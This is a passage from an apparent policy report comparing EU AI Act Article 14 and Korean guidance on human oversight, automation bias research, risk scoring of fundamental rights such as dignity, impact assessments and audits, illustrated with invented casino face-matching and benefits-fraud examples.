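Under human supervision, the Korean notice covers criteria for stepping in, a way to stop or change the system, regular checks and training. The ministry's operator guideline turns these into eight of its 65 self-check questions. Operators check, for example, whether the system warns someone and requests a review when something abnormal happens, whether they can pause it, restart it or switch off a function, and whether someone is assigned to carry out the regular checks, and how often. The ministry also tells companies that supervision doesn't mean watching the system around the clock and that existing staff can do it. It considers clear criteria and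 the authority to step in immediately more important.

The model form contains sample triggers with numbers:

- The system reports 85 per cent confidence in a result when the threshold is 95 per cent. A person then adjusts the sensitivity or the threshold to suit the situation.
- The system states that it cannot decide from the data it has. A person writes the answer, which the company can use to retrain the model.
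- A financial transaction exceeds 1 billion won. A person checks the result and approves it before the transaction goes ahead.

These are more concrete than anything in Article 14, but the first is odd because a person who can lower the threshold in response to a warning may make the warning disappear while the doubtful result remains.

The ministry's example of human involvement has another weakness. A British health service agency uses software to extract data from about 54 million paper prescriptions and other documents a month, and sends documents with low confidence scores to human reviewers. This saves a great deal of work, but if the software misreads a prescription and gives it a high score, no reviewer sees it.

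| | EU: Article 14 and draft standard | Korea: notice and guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Article 14 will bind providers, from December 2027 for listed uses | The Act binds operators, but the details are recommendations |
| When a person may step in | In any particular situation | When the operator's criteria apply, mostly after something abnormal |
| Stopping the system | A stop button or similar procedure, ending in a safe state | An emergency stop or another way to halt or change the system |
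| Automation bias | Overseers must be able to remain aware of it; the draft has a clause on testing | None of the eight questions mentions it |
| Regular checks | Overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies | A schedule and a person in charge |
| Two-person check | Required for remote biometric identification, with exceptions | None of the eight questions mentions it |

The biggest practical difference is when a person steps in. A wrong flag on a benefits claim usually looks the same as a correct one. Under Article 14, the caseworker must be able to reject it, but a Korean operator whose criteria cover only malfunctions might never send it to a person. The operator could avoid this by requiring a person to approve every suspension, much as the form suggests for large transactions.

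The ministry is more explicit about maintenance. The form's monthly check would help catch a slow decline in accuracy, which an overseer who reviews individual cases could easily miss. An EU provider could reasonably copy this check.

### A face-identification system in numbers

Suppose a casino group uses cameras to look for people it has barred, and that national law permits this. The two-person check applies, and a guard may not turn anyone away until two reviewers have confirmed the match. All the numbers here are invented:

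- The system raises 400 alerts a day.
- Five per cent of the alerts are right, so 20 concern people whom the group has barred and 380 concern other visitors.
- A proper review takes three minutes.
- Each reviewer can spend six hours of a shift on reviews.

Reviewing 400 alerts once each, at three minutes per review, takes 20 hours and requires four reviewers a day. Reviewing each alert twice takes 40 hours and requires seven. If the casinos open every day and each reviewer works five days a week, the group needs ten employees to fill those seven positions, before holidays and sick leave. If it keeps two reviews per alert but pays for only two reviewers a day, each has 54 seconds per alert.

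Sending only accepted alerts to a second reviewer would take fewer staff hours, because nobody will act on an alert the first reviewer has rejected. A careful first reviewer might accept 37 alerts, which would reduce the total to about 22 hours, or four reviewers. This seems to fit the wording of paragraph 5. But the second reviewer would know that a colleague had accepted every alert in the queue, which makes it harder to judge each match independently. To reduce this problem, the group could mix in some rejected alerts without saying which they are.

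Now suppose a reviewer accepts 95 per cent of alerts, whatever the pictures show. A careful reviewer, by comparison, accepts 90 per cent of the right alerts and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If reviewers make their mistakes independently, the daily results are roughly these:

| Who reviews | Barred people identified, out of 20 | Other visitors wrongly identified, out of 380 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 380 |
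| One reviewer who accepts 95 per cent | 19 | 361 |
| Two reviewers who each accept 95 per cent | 18 | 343 |
| One careful reviewer | 18 | 19 |
| One careful reviewer and one who accepts 95 per cent | 17 | 18 |
| Two careful reviewers | 16 | 1 |

With two inattentive reviewers, the casino formally meets the requirement but still turns away 343 innocent visitors a day. Adding an inattentive reviewer to a careful one makes almost no difference. Two careful reviewers do very well, with only one wrong identification, though they miss four of the 20 barred people. The real number of wrong identifications would probably be higher, because a visitor who closely resembles a barred person is likely to fool both reviewers.

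Management might not notice the problem, because a reviewer who takes ten seconds per alert gets through all 400 in a little over an hour and looks very productive. Managers also could not judge the quality of the review from the logged acceptance rate alone. Accepting 95 per cent of alerts is terrible here because so few are right, but if 95 per cent were right, a perfect reviewer would accept exactly that many.

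### Do overseers catch mistakes?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveyed 41 such policies in 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal. Green argued that people were generally unable to do what the policies asked of them, and that the policies therefore gave false reassurance and let agencies and vendors escape responsibility for faulty tools.

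Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have since tested human oversight in hiring and lending, as they describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes, to represent job performance, and play a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back, to represent repaying a loan. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

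In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants twelve times. Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told those who received advice which model it came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two models about equally. Without a model, they somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, their gender bias disappeared but their nationality bias remained. With the generic model, which favoured men and Germans, their choices turned against women and Italians.

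Participants chose an applicant only about 55 per cent of the time even when the AI graded that person clearly higher, a pattern Gaudeul and colleagues describe as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. People ignored much of the advice, but it still changed the direction of the discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

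The experiment is limited because doing sums is a poor substitute for a job and participants saw only six characteristics of each applicant. Their pay also depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, which the generic models predicted better (91.7 per cent accuracy in lending, against 84.5 per cent for the fair model). Participants therefore had a financial reason to follow the model that discriminated, though some employers and lenders do too.

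The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is not enough and that organisations should monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions. This seems right, partly because discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A caseworker who reads one flagged claim can't tell that the software flags one ethnic group twice as often as another, so someone has to compare the rates.

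Experiments in medicine are easier to interpret because the cases have right answers. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, but still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, bad advice reduced accuracy whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI, so the problem may be partly about advice in general.

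Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38 (about 7 per cent of all assessments). Time pressure did not make such switches more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger. After filtering, the researchers had too little data for more than descriptive statistics.

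The 7 per cent cannot be compared directly with the radiologists' results, which look far worse, because the two are calculated from different sets of cases. The pathology figure is the share of harmful switches among all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. The radiology figures are error rates for only the cases with wrong advice. A provider could make its oversight look much better by calculating its rate across all assessments.

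People also reject correct advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. In both groups, fewer than 10 per cent followed wrong advice from the AI, and rejecting correct advice was more common. The experiment did not cover cases in which an AI fails to raise an alarm and the person also misses the problem.

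Better explanations may help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that fairness explanations led to fairer decisions in a parole experiment. However, it measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. This measure has the same flaw as the casino's acceptance rate, because agreeing with a correct recommendation is not bias.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, which fits the experiments fairly well. Green was right that nobody should assume overseers help, but too pessimistic if he meant that they never do. A standards committee could not simply apply an error rate from these studies to benefits software.

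### What has answered Green's critique

Lawmakers and researchers have dealt with part of this problem. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and mentions automation bias by name, and the draft standard has a clause on testing for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, defines human oversight as deliberate and effective. To be effective, oversight must reduce the occurrence and severity of harm, including harm caused by the oversight itself, such as when a reviewer wrongly overrides a good system. The framework also covers the overseer's knowledge, skills and motivation, and includes a template that people can fill in for a particular use.

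Green proposed that a public agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a benefits office to describe how it will implement human oversight, but not to show that the oversight works or to get approval from anyone outside the office.

### Checklists and experiments

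The usual way to check compliance is with a list of questions. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes checks that an operator can take control at any time and that the system records its actions and decisions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has more probing questions, such as who is responsible for oversight, at which stages it takes place, and how the overseer learns of anomalies.

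An inspector can answer most of these questions in a day, from documents and a demonstration. A good checklist proves that the controls exist and that someone has a duty to use them. The controls matter because an overseer can't stop a system without a stop button. But the casino with two inattentive reviewers would pass, because it has two trained people with authority, a confirm button for each and a complete log.

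An experiment can test this more directly. Langer and colleagues suggest watching overseers at work for a set period and recording whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. The casino could do a small version of this with AESIA's forced errors, giving each reviewer 20 staged wrong matches in a practice queue and requiring at least 18 rejections. A reviewer who accepts 95 per cent of alerts would have practically no chance of passing, while the careful reviewer, who accepts 5 per cent of wrong matches, would pass about 92 per cent of the time. Like the test for caseworkers, the queue would need some true matches.

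Even a good result holds only for the reviewers, software version and kind of case tested. The casino might have to repeat the test after an update or when new reviewers join. Proper studies also require expertise that a small company probably lacks. And a provider that tests the product with its own volunteers learns little about how reviewers will perform at a deployer that gives them 54 seconds per alert.

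Biometrics is ahead of other fields here. An ISO/IEC document on testing a human examiner and a biometric system together covers workload, examiners' bias and their perception of the system's accuracy, according to iTeh's *Information technology — Biometrics — Evaluation of examiner assisted biometric applications*. Checking a single match is a different job from noticing that the whole system has started to go wrong, and ISO/IEC (2025) treats support for manual review and support for human oversight as separate subjects in its standard on biometric identification.

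A test of this kind works for faces because someone knows who the person in the picture is, but fairness has no known correct answer to check against. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), ask whether a deployer's overseer in hiring would be bound by the provider's interpretation of fairness. If the two interpretations differ, the same decision may count as automation bias under one and good judgment under the other. They conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only viable way to prove that automation bias has occurred.

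*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) is more pessimistic about inspection. It argues that Article 14 requires a person to be *able* to override, not to be present, and that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can. It models an alternative in which a provider commits to a payment that depends on the outcome, so that it loses money if its oversight fails. How well this works would depend on how large a payment the courts would enforce. It would also do little about harms that nobody notices, such as when a claimant never finds out that the flag was wrong.

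Langer and colleagues favour combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. They warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the company explains its choices only afterwards. For the benefits software, the vendor could check the buttons and logs against a checklist at every release. The office could run a forced-error test with its own caseworkers before launch and periodically afterwards, though Article 14 does not clearly require either the office or the vendor to run one.

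## Human dignity as a risk to be scored

Someone had to set the pass mark for the casino reviewers' forced-error test at 18 rejections out of 20. Providers have to make the same kind of decision about every risk that a high-risk system poses to people's rights. Article 9 of the AI Act requires them to reduce each risk until they judge the remainder acceptable, but legislators did not set an acceptable level. Before a company can make that judgment about human dignity, it has to turn dignity into something it can estimate.

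### Four steps from dignity to risk

The European standards committee takes four steps to turn human dignity into a risk to be scored. All four appear in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public draft of the quality management standard.

1. Dignity becomes fundamental rights. In the introduction, the drafters describe these rights as universal legal guarantees without which people cannot secure their freedoms and their dignity.
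2. Interference with a right becomes a harm. The definition of harm covers injury or damage to health, "interference with the fundamental rights" of a person or group, and damage to property or the environment.
3. Anything that could cause the harm becomes a hazard.
4. The harm gets a probability and a severity, and the combination of the two is the risk.

The fourth step comes from Article 3 of the AI Act, which defines risk in the same way. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* describes the result as protecting fundamental rights through product safety tools. These tools are old, but Ho-Dac (2023) points out in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* that no earlier EU law of this type had listed fundamental rights alongside health and safety.

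Human dignity is the first right in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and it is inviolable. It loses that rank in the first step toward technical requirements. The draft standard presents dignity as the purpose of the other rights and places it in an introduction, where standards writers may not put requirements.

The second step changes the meaning of the legal term "interference". A human rights lawyer who finds an interference, such as a tax inspection that affects private life, then asks whether the state can justify it. The draft treats an interference as a harm whether or not it can be justified, and the provider decides how much of it to accept. This at first favors benefits claimants, because a lawful fraud check counts as a harm just as an unlawful one does. But the provider's own criteria then replace the question of whether the interference is justified.

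Under Korea's official guideline on impact assessment, an assessment should identify how a product might affect human dignity and fundamental rights. But seventeen pages later, a note to companies describes dignity and the right to pursue happiness as "meaningless" (무의미) items to assess, because they only supplement more specific rights.

The note makes legal sense because Article 10 of Korea's constitution protects dignity in general terms, and lawyers normally apply the most specific right that fits. The guideline also includes rights that the Constitutional Court has derived by interpretation, such as the rights to life, health and control over one's personal information. Dignity still matters as a source of other rights.

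The guideline's table lists eleven rights that a product or service could affect, from life to academic freedom, and problems arise when none of them fits. Biased welfare fraud prediction appears under equality, because it could put only low-income people under close surveillance. The table omits the right to social security, although the constitution guarantees it. It also has no right that would cover a claimant who is in no protected group and loses no money, but has to prove her honesty every few months because of a score. The drafters expect to update the table, so both gaps could be filled.

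### The draft standard on risk management

The details of the European method are in a separate draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also known as prEN 18228. The committee finished the text in December 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), and it went out for public enquiry in May 2026. Its main clauses follow the order in which a provider would do the work:

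1. Set the criteria. Management adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The provider then writes criteria for each residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) and for all of them together.
2. Analyse. The provider looks at the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards and estimates the risks.
3. Evaluate. It compares each estimate with the criteria.
4. Test. It works from a written test plan, if necessary under real conditions.
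5. Control. It reduces the risks, checks that the measures work and evaluates what remains. Under Article 9, changes to the design come first, then safeguards, then information and training for deployers.
6. Evaluate the overall residual risk and review the whole process.
7. Keep collecting information before and after launch, and act on it.

For step 2, the drafters distinguish a hazard, a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and a harm. In the benefits software, the hazard might be old fraud cases that come mostly from one district because inspectors used to concentrate on it. In the risk scenario, the model learns to give claims from that district higher scores. The hazardous situation arises when an honest person from the district makes a claim, and the harm is the payment she loses. Separating these stages is useful because a provider can intervene at several of them. It could correct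 the data, leave out the address, or keep paying until a caseworker has checked the claim.

Step 1 decides the outcome. The scope clause requires providers to establish objective criteria for risk acceptability, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers should also take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, meaning what people in the field currently accept as good practice. This helps somewhat with a common product like a lift, but good practice on the risk of wrongly accusing people of benefit fraud is much harder to find.

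The clauses on criteria take up about four pages in the main part of the draft, and anyone who claims to conform has to meet them. The guidance on rights takes up five pages in Annex C, which is only informative. Annex C includes a part on setting acceptability criteria for interferences with rights, where a provider is most likely to need help. A one-page annex on the evidence behind the criteria is also informative. The draft makes only one other document part of its requirements, the draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, so the Charter is not included.

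One heading in Annex C, on how the protection of fundamental rights varies between countries and between rights, suggests why this material is in an annex and not a binding clause. A standards committee has no authority to settle these differences, and a binding clause that got them wrong could give companies a legal advantage for breaking the law. The annex is a reasonable place for a summary of the law but a worse one for the method of setting criteria, because a provider who skips it can still claim to conform.

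The European draft improves on the Korean operator form, where severity depends on money lost and harm to life or body. The draft excludes risks to the company itself, such as fines or bad publicity, and counts property damage only when it can affect someone's health, safety or rights.

They also copied the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Under that definition, harm to health or property must be serious to qualify, but any breach of the legal obligations that protect fundamental rights qualifies, regardless of its severity or how many people it affects. A provider might therefore accept a risk to equality before launch and have to report the first case of unlawful discrimination afterwards.

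### Consulting the people affected

One way to choose better criteria is to ask the people who would bear the risk. In Annex A of the 2025 quality management draft, the drafters include "defining risk acceptability criteria" among the possible purposes of a consultation. The vendor of the benefits software would take five steps:

- set aside money and staff so that it can consult claimants or their representatives properly
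- identify who could suffer from the software, concentrating on disadvantaged and under-represented groups
- decide what the consultation is for
- choose a method that suits people's age and accessibility needs, and tell them enough about the software to understand what it could do to them
- carry out the consultation, write down the findings and tell participants the outcome

The drafters want consultation to begin before design work and continue through testing. Where direct consultation is impossible, the provider should consider alternatives such as consulting human rights organisations. A consultation could lead the provider to change the system's intended purpose, for example from choosing whose payment to suspend to choosing whom to phone. If the provider wants to measure effects on people during tests, it should first inform them of the risks and get their express consent.

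All of this is only advice, but two clauses use "shall" and come closer to a duty. When setting up its processes, a provider shall consider the need to involve interested parties, including affected persons, "if applicable". The instructions for use shall also describe, where applicable, what deployers need to do so that affected persons can give feedback after launch. An auditor could ask for evidence that the vendor had considered involving claimants, but could not require it to have spoken to any.

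*BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a description of the published standard by the British standards body BSI, lists consultation on fundamental rights and estimating the impact on affected persons among the standard's subjects. The old Annex A covered these subjects. BSI lists them next to the comparisons with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, which were also annexes, so consultation has probably remained advice. The description does not mention dignity.

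### Two providers and the same 1,000 people

Suppose two providers offer the benefits office the same kind of software, which flags claims for a fraud check. All the numbers here are invented. The office has 100,000 claimants a year, of whom 2,000 are committing fraud. Of the 98,000 honest claimants, 10,000 belong to an ethnic minority. Caseworkers clear two thirds of the wrongly flagged claimants before any payment stops, and the rest lose their payments for about six weeks.

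| Honest claimants | Number | Wrongly flagged | Payment wrongly suspended | Share suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority | 10,000 | 900 | 300 | 3.0 per cent |
| Everyone else | 88,000 | 2,100 | 700 | 0.8 per cent |
| All | 98,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 per cent |

Both providers get these results in testing. They also agree on severity, and rate a six-week suspension as 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, because people may fall behind on rent but will get the money back. They differ only in the criteria that they wrote beforehand:

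- Provider A accepts a harm of severity 3 if it affects no more than 2 per cent of honest claimants a year. The result is 1.0 per cent, so A releases the software.
- Provider B accepts the same harm if it affects no more than 1 per cent of honest claimants in any group that discrimination law protects. The result for the minority is 3.0 per cent, so B does not release it.

Both criteria are objective in the ordinary sense, since anyone could apply them to the same data and get the same answer. The draft's scope clause sets no level that would make either one wrong. Annex C might favour B's approach, but A may ignore it.

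A's criterion is also much looser than it looks. If the rate for everyone else stayed the same, A could go on selling the software until 12.6 per cent of the honest minority claimants lost their payments, which is when the average would reach 2 per cent. A would still have to check its data for bias under Article 10, and a court could still find that the office had discriminated, because following a risk standard creates no presumption of compliance with discrimination law. But these checks may come late, and a claimant would have to bring the court case.

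B could meet its own criterion by continuing payments during a check, which would reduce wrong suspensions to zero. But the software would still select 900 honest minority claimants for a fraud check, 9 per cent of that group, compared with 2.4 per cent of everyone else. Those selected would have to bring bank statements to an interview and explain who sleeps at their home. Whether B sees a problem depends on whether it listed groundless investigations as a harm in its table, and how severe it rated them. Nobody would lose money, but selecting people this way is close to what the EU's expert group meant by sorting and scoring people.

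### Why rights may not work like safety risks

*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulating AI by risk is difficult mainly because the risks are to the protection of fundamental rights. The example shows several reasons why these risks are hard to regulate.

Risk management leaves out necessity. Under Article 52 of the Charter, a limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Article 37 of Korea's constitution has a similar rule. Suppose a simple comparison of declared income with tax records would catch 900 of the 2,000 frauds and wrongly flag 500 people, while the AI system would catch 100 more frauds and wrongly flag 2,500 more people. A lawyer would ask why the office needs the AI system. Providers A and B never ask this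 question, because they start from a system they have already decided to sell.

There is also no agreed scale for the harms. Engineers can compare a burn with a fracture by days in hospital, but there is no unit for comparing a lost week's rent with a false accusation. The drafters seem to know this, since they added a note to their definition saying that severity does not have to be a number. For rights, the provider should consider the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether anyone can remedy it, and whether it falls on children or others who are disproportionately at risk. The list is sensible, but two careful people could use it and reach different ratings.

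The number of people affected is a reasonable item on that list for deciding which problem to fix first, but less so for deciding whether a problem is acceptable, because the 300 minority claimants do not have weaker rights for being few. Rights exist largely to protect people whose treatment an average would hide. The item about people disproportionately at risk can counter this, but the provider decides how much weight each item gets.

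Sources disagree about whether standards bodies should deal with fundamental rights. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, considered these rights "clearly beyond the expertise and remit" of the European standards bodies in *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, its paper on the draft Act. Ho-Dac reports a similar view among people who think rights are a matter for the EU as a political body under its constitutional rules. She herself thinks standards have to deal with rights, because the risks of high-risk AI are largely risks of infringing them. She also expects standards to make engineers more aware of rights.

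Dignity raises a harder objection to risk scoring, because many lawyers hold that it may not be balanced against other interests at all. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court held that the state would be treating the innocent people on board as mere objects in order to save others, no matter how many people on the ground might survive. An acceptability criterion that sets a probability below which an act becomes permissible cannot express this reasoning.

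### What medical devices and courts can show

Defenders of the risk approach can point to medical devices. The risk management standard for these devices, ISO 14971, also requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels, in nearly the same words. The AI committee took its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971, and its definition of risk management from an ISO/IEC guide for medical device standards. People accept pacemakers and insulin pumps whose makers set these criteria. The method is now spreading to medical AI. The Estonian standards body EVS (2026) lists new guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning.

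The comparison shows that a process standard can work without fixed limits. Listing hazards, keeping records, reducing a risk by design before writing a warning, and monitoring the system after launch are good practices for a benefits vendor too, and B would not have found the 300 claimants without them.

Other features of medicine do not apply to public benefits. A patient who bears the risk of a pacemaker also benefits from it and can usually refuse it, whereas the benefits office gains from the software and claimants bear the risk. Manufacturers can look up the complication rates of similar devices, but no such literature exists for wrong fraud flags. An outside body also examines most devices with serious risks before sale, whereas providers of AI for public benefits assess their own systems, which makes their freedom to set their own criteria much more worrying.

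Defenders can also reply, correctly, that courts balance rights all the time. Privacy, property and freedom of expression all have limits, and a benefits office may investigate fraud, so it is wrong to claim that rights can never yield. Even dignity can be part of this balancing. Ho-Dac cites *Omega Spielhallen* (2004), where the EU's Court of Justice let the city of Bonn ban a laser game in which players pretended to kill each other. Dignity was the reason for restricting a company's economic freedom in that case, so it does not show that a company may restrict dignity.

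The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from several agencies and flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but it held that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance with the right to private life. One of its main reasons was that nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.

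The court did balance, but under conditions that a company's risk file does not meet. Both sides argued their case, the judges gave public reasons, and the losing side could appeal. The judges also started with the aim and asked whether the interference was justified. Provider A recorded its 2 per cent in an internal document that claimants cannot see.

The objection and the reply are therefore both partly right. A provider can reasonably use probability and severity to find harms, rank them and check whether a safeguard has reduced them, but the method is much weaker as a justification for the harm that remains. The draft lets a provider fix part of this problem, because an objective criterion does not have to be a percentage. The provider could state that it will not release the software if a less intrusive method catches nearly as much fraud, or if the software uses ethnic origin to choose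 people for checks. The second criterion has no threshold and is easy to test. However, the draft's scope clause does not require criteria like these.

### Impact assessments before use

Some of the missing questions could come up later, when someone wants to use the system on particular people. An impact assessment is a documented study of how a system may affect people's rights, done before the system is used. The table compares three versions of the assessment.

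| | EU: Article 27 | Korea: Article 35 | Council of Europe: HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Public bodies, companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | AI business operators that offer high-impact AI must "endeavour" to do it | No one has to; states may use it for public bodies and companies |
| When | Before first use, with updates | Before offering the product; repeating it after major changes is a recommendation | Before use, with regular reviews |
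| Who takes part | No duty to consult; a recital suggests involving affected groups | No duty to consult; outside experts are optional | Stakeholder engagement is one of its four parts |
| Publication | Results go to an authority; public authorities also register a summary | The company decides | No duty |
| Power to stop a deployment | None of its own | None | None in law |

In the 2024 text of the Act, Article 27 requires the benefits office to describe how and how often it will use the software, which groups the software may affect, what specific risks it poses to them, how people will oversee it, and what the office will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The office then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. A summary of the assessment goes into an EU database that the public can read, although entries from the police and migration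 authorities go into a closed part.

The office can avoid much of this work because, in similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. If it bought the software from Provider A, it could adopt A's view that a 1.0 per cent suspension rate is acceptable. The authority that receives the results could still use its general powers to restrict a dangerous system.

Article 27 also does not require an account of necessity, although the GDPR does. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an organisation planning high-risk processing of personal data must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and must seek the views of the people concerned where appropriate. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection authority before starting, and the authority can prohibit the processing. A claimants' group that wants to stop the software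 may therefore get further with this older privacy assessment than with the one under Article 27. Where the two overlap, Article 27 lets the office build on the privacy assessment.

Korea gives the assessment to the vendor rather than the office using the software. In the guideline's example, a company sells schools software that marks students' work. The company does the assessment, the school counts as the user, and the student is the affected person. The benefits vendor would likewise assess its own product, and an office that only uses the software would have no duty under Article 35 except to give assessed products priority consideration when buying. The vendor knows the model well but may never have met a claimant. In the EU, the vendor has to manage risks and the office has to assess its own use.

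The guideline divides a Korean assessment into three stages:

1. Preparation. The company checks whether the system is high-impact and describes its purpose, users, affected people, and the choices they have, such as refusing the AI's result.
2. Assessment. It lists the people affected directly, indirectly or unexpectedly, describes how the system works and writes risk scenarios, including unlikely ones. For each scenario it names the rights involved and rates the effect.
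3. Follow-up. It plans improvements, prepares for the harm it foresees, and decides whether to keep the documents and publish the result.

The rating form has three scales with four levels each. Size and likelihood run up to "very high", and duration runs from short-term to "intergenerational". The company also lists the measures it already has in place. The duration and likelihood scales match those in UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, which the drafters used as a reference. UNESCO's assessment also includes a scale for how far a harm can be put right. The Korean form leaves this out, although it matters a great deal to the benefits claimant whether she has lost six weeks' money or her home.

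An invented case in the guideline shows how the form works. Software gives a student's essay a C+ and estimates a 40 to 70 per cent chance that AI wrote it. The professor adopts the mark. After the student complains, the professor rereads the essay and raises the mark to B, but the student objects that the software's C+ also influenced the second reading. The sample form rates the effect on the student's right to know as high in size, very high in likelihood, and short-term. The safeguards are an appeal procedure and a report on the grounds for the mark.

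The form specifies no consequence for a rating of "very high". It has no formula for combining the ratings, unlike the operator guideline's model form, which adds up its scores but leaves out rights. It also sets no level at which the company should hold the product back.

The guideline covers more people than the Act, which counts someone as affected only if the effect is significant. It recommends including relatives, other vulnerable groups and people whom nobody expected to be affected, but it does not recommend talking to them. Developers, operators and the legal team can write the scenarios, with outside experts if the company wants them. Stakeholders' opinions appear only in the follow-up stage, as feedback to take into account. Keeping the documents is voluntary too, though useful if a public buyer asks for them.

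The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has the method that gives affected people the strongest role. Its committee on AI adopted HUDERIA, an impact assessment for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, in November 2024. A team first analyses the context in which the system will operate and decides how much further assessment it needs. The team then engages with stakeholders as a step in its own right, not as an optional source of feedback, before it assesses the risks and impacts and writes a mitigation plan.

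HUDERIA still uses probability and severity, with severity depending on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. It includes more people in the scoring, but the problems of scoring remain. It is also only guidance, and states may choose another method of assessment. The Council's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states that join it to have some way of assessing and reducing risks to human rights, and to consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Governments therefore decide whether to stop a deployment, and an assessment can only inform that decision.

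The EU may get a more detailed method of its own. AI Standards Hub's *Impact assessment in the context of the EU Fundamental Rights*, an entry in a British database of standards, lists a CEN and CENELEC project on the subject that had not reached the draft stage in October 2024. The Commission also has to provide a questionnaire for Article 27, but had not done so when the Korean guideline came out. The Korean drafters said they would adjust their stages to match international rules once those rules were final.

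### Do the assessments change anything?

There is little evidence so far. Article 27 does not apply until December 2027, so no deployer has yet had to complete an assessment under it. Korea's Article 35 took effect in January 2026, but companies decide whether to publish or even keep an assessment, so outsiders cannot count how many exist. The three completed forms in the Korean guideline are for imaginary products.

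In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 central government organisations about their use of AI and found that they had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. This was four years after the SyRI judgment, and wrong fraud accusations had already become a national scandal. The survey shows how often organisations skip risk assessments when little forces them to do them, which is worrying for a Korean duty that only requires companies to try. It does not show whether the organisations that did assess their systems changed them as a result.

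To find that out, researchers would need assessments from before and after a consultation, along with the decisions that followed. They could count how often a company changed the design, narrowed the purpose or gave up the project. A regulator could collect most of this by adding a question to the form about what the company decided differently because of the assessment.

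## What audits and certificates can check

Korean companies may keep their impact assessments private, and in the EU the public will see only summaries. An audit should give outsiders firmer evidence, but CEN-CENELEC's 2025 draft quality management standard lets a company audit itself, even though it calls an audit a "systematic and independent process."

### Three objects of an audit

An auditor can examine how a company works, whether its product meets the requirements, or what happens to people when someone uses the product.

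| What the auditor examines | Typical evidence | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The management system | Policies, job descriptions, training records, minutes, a sample of project files | Whether any particular product works |
| The product's conformity | Technical documentation, test results, sometimes the software itself | How customers use it, and whether the provider's own limits are acceptable |
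| The effects on people | Real decisions and outcomes compared by group, complaints, interviews | Why the effects occurred, and what happened to people who left no record |

Provider A from the benefits example could do well in the first two rows, because it has a policy on acceptable risk and its product stays under the limit A set for itself. An auditor examining effects would start with the claimants and find the gap between the ethnic minority and everyone else, but would need a criterion from outside A's files, such as discrimination law, to call this a failure.

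### Who assesses conformity in the EU

Under the AI Act, a provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. Only some assessments involve an outside assessor, called a notified body. The table is based on the European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendment.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | The provider alone |
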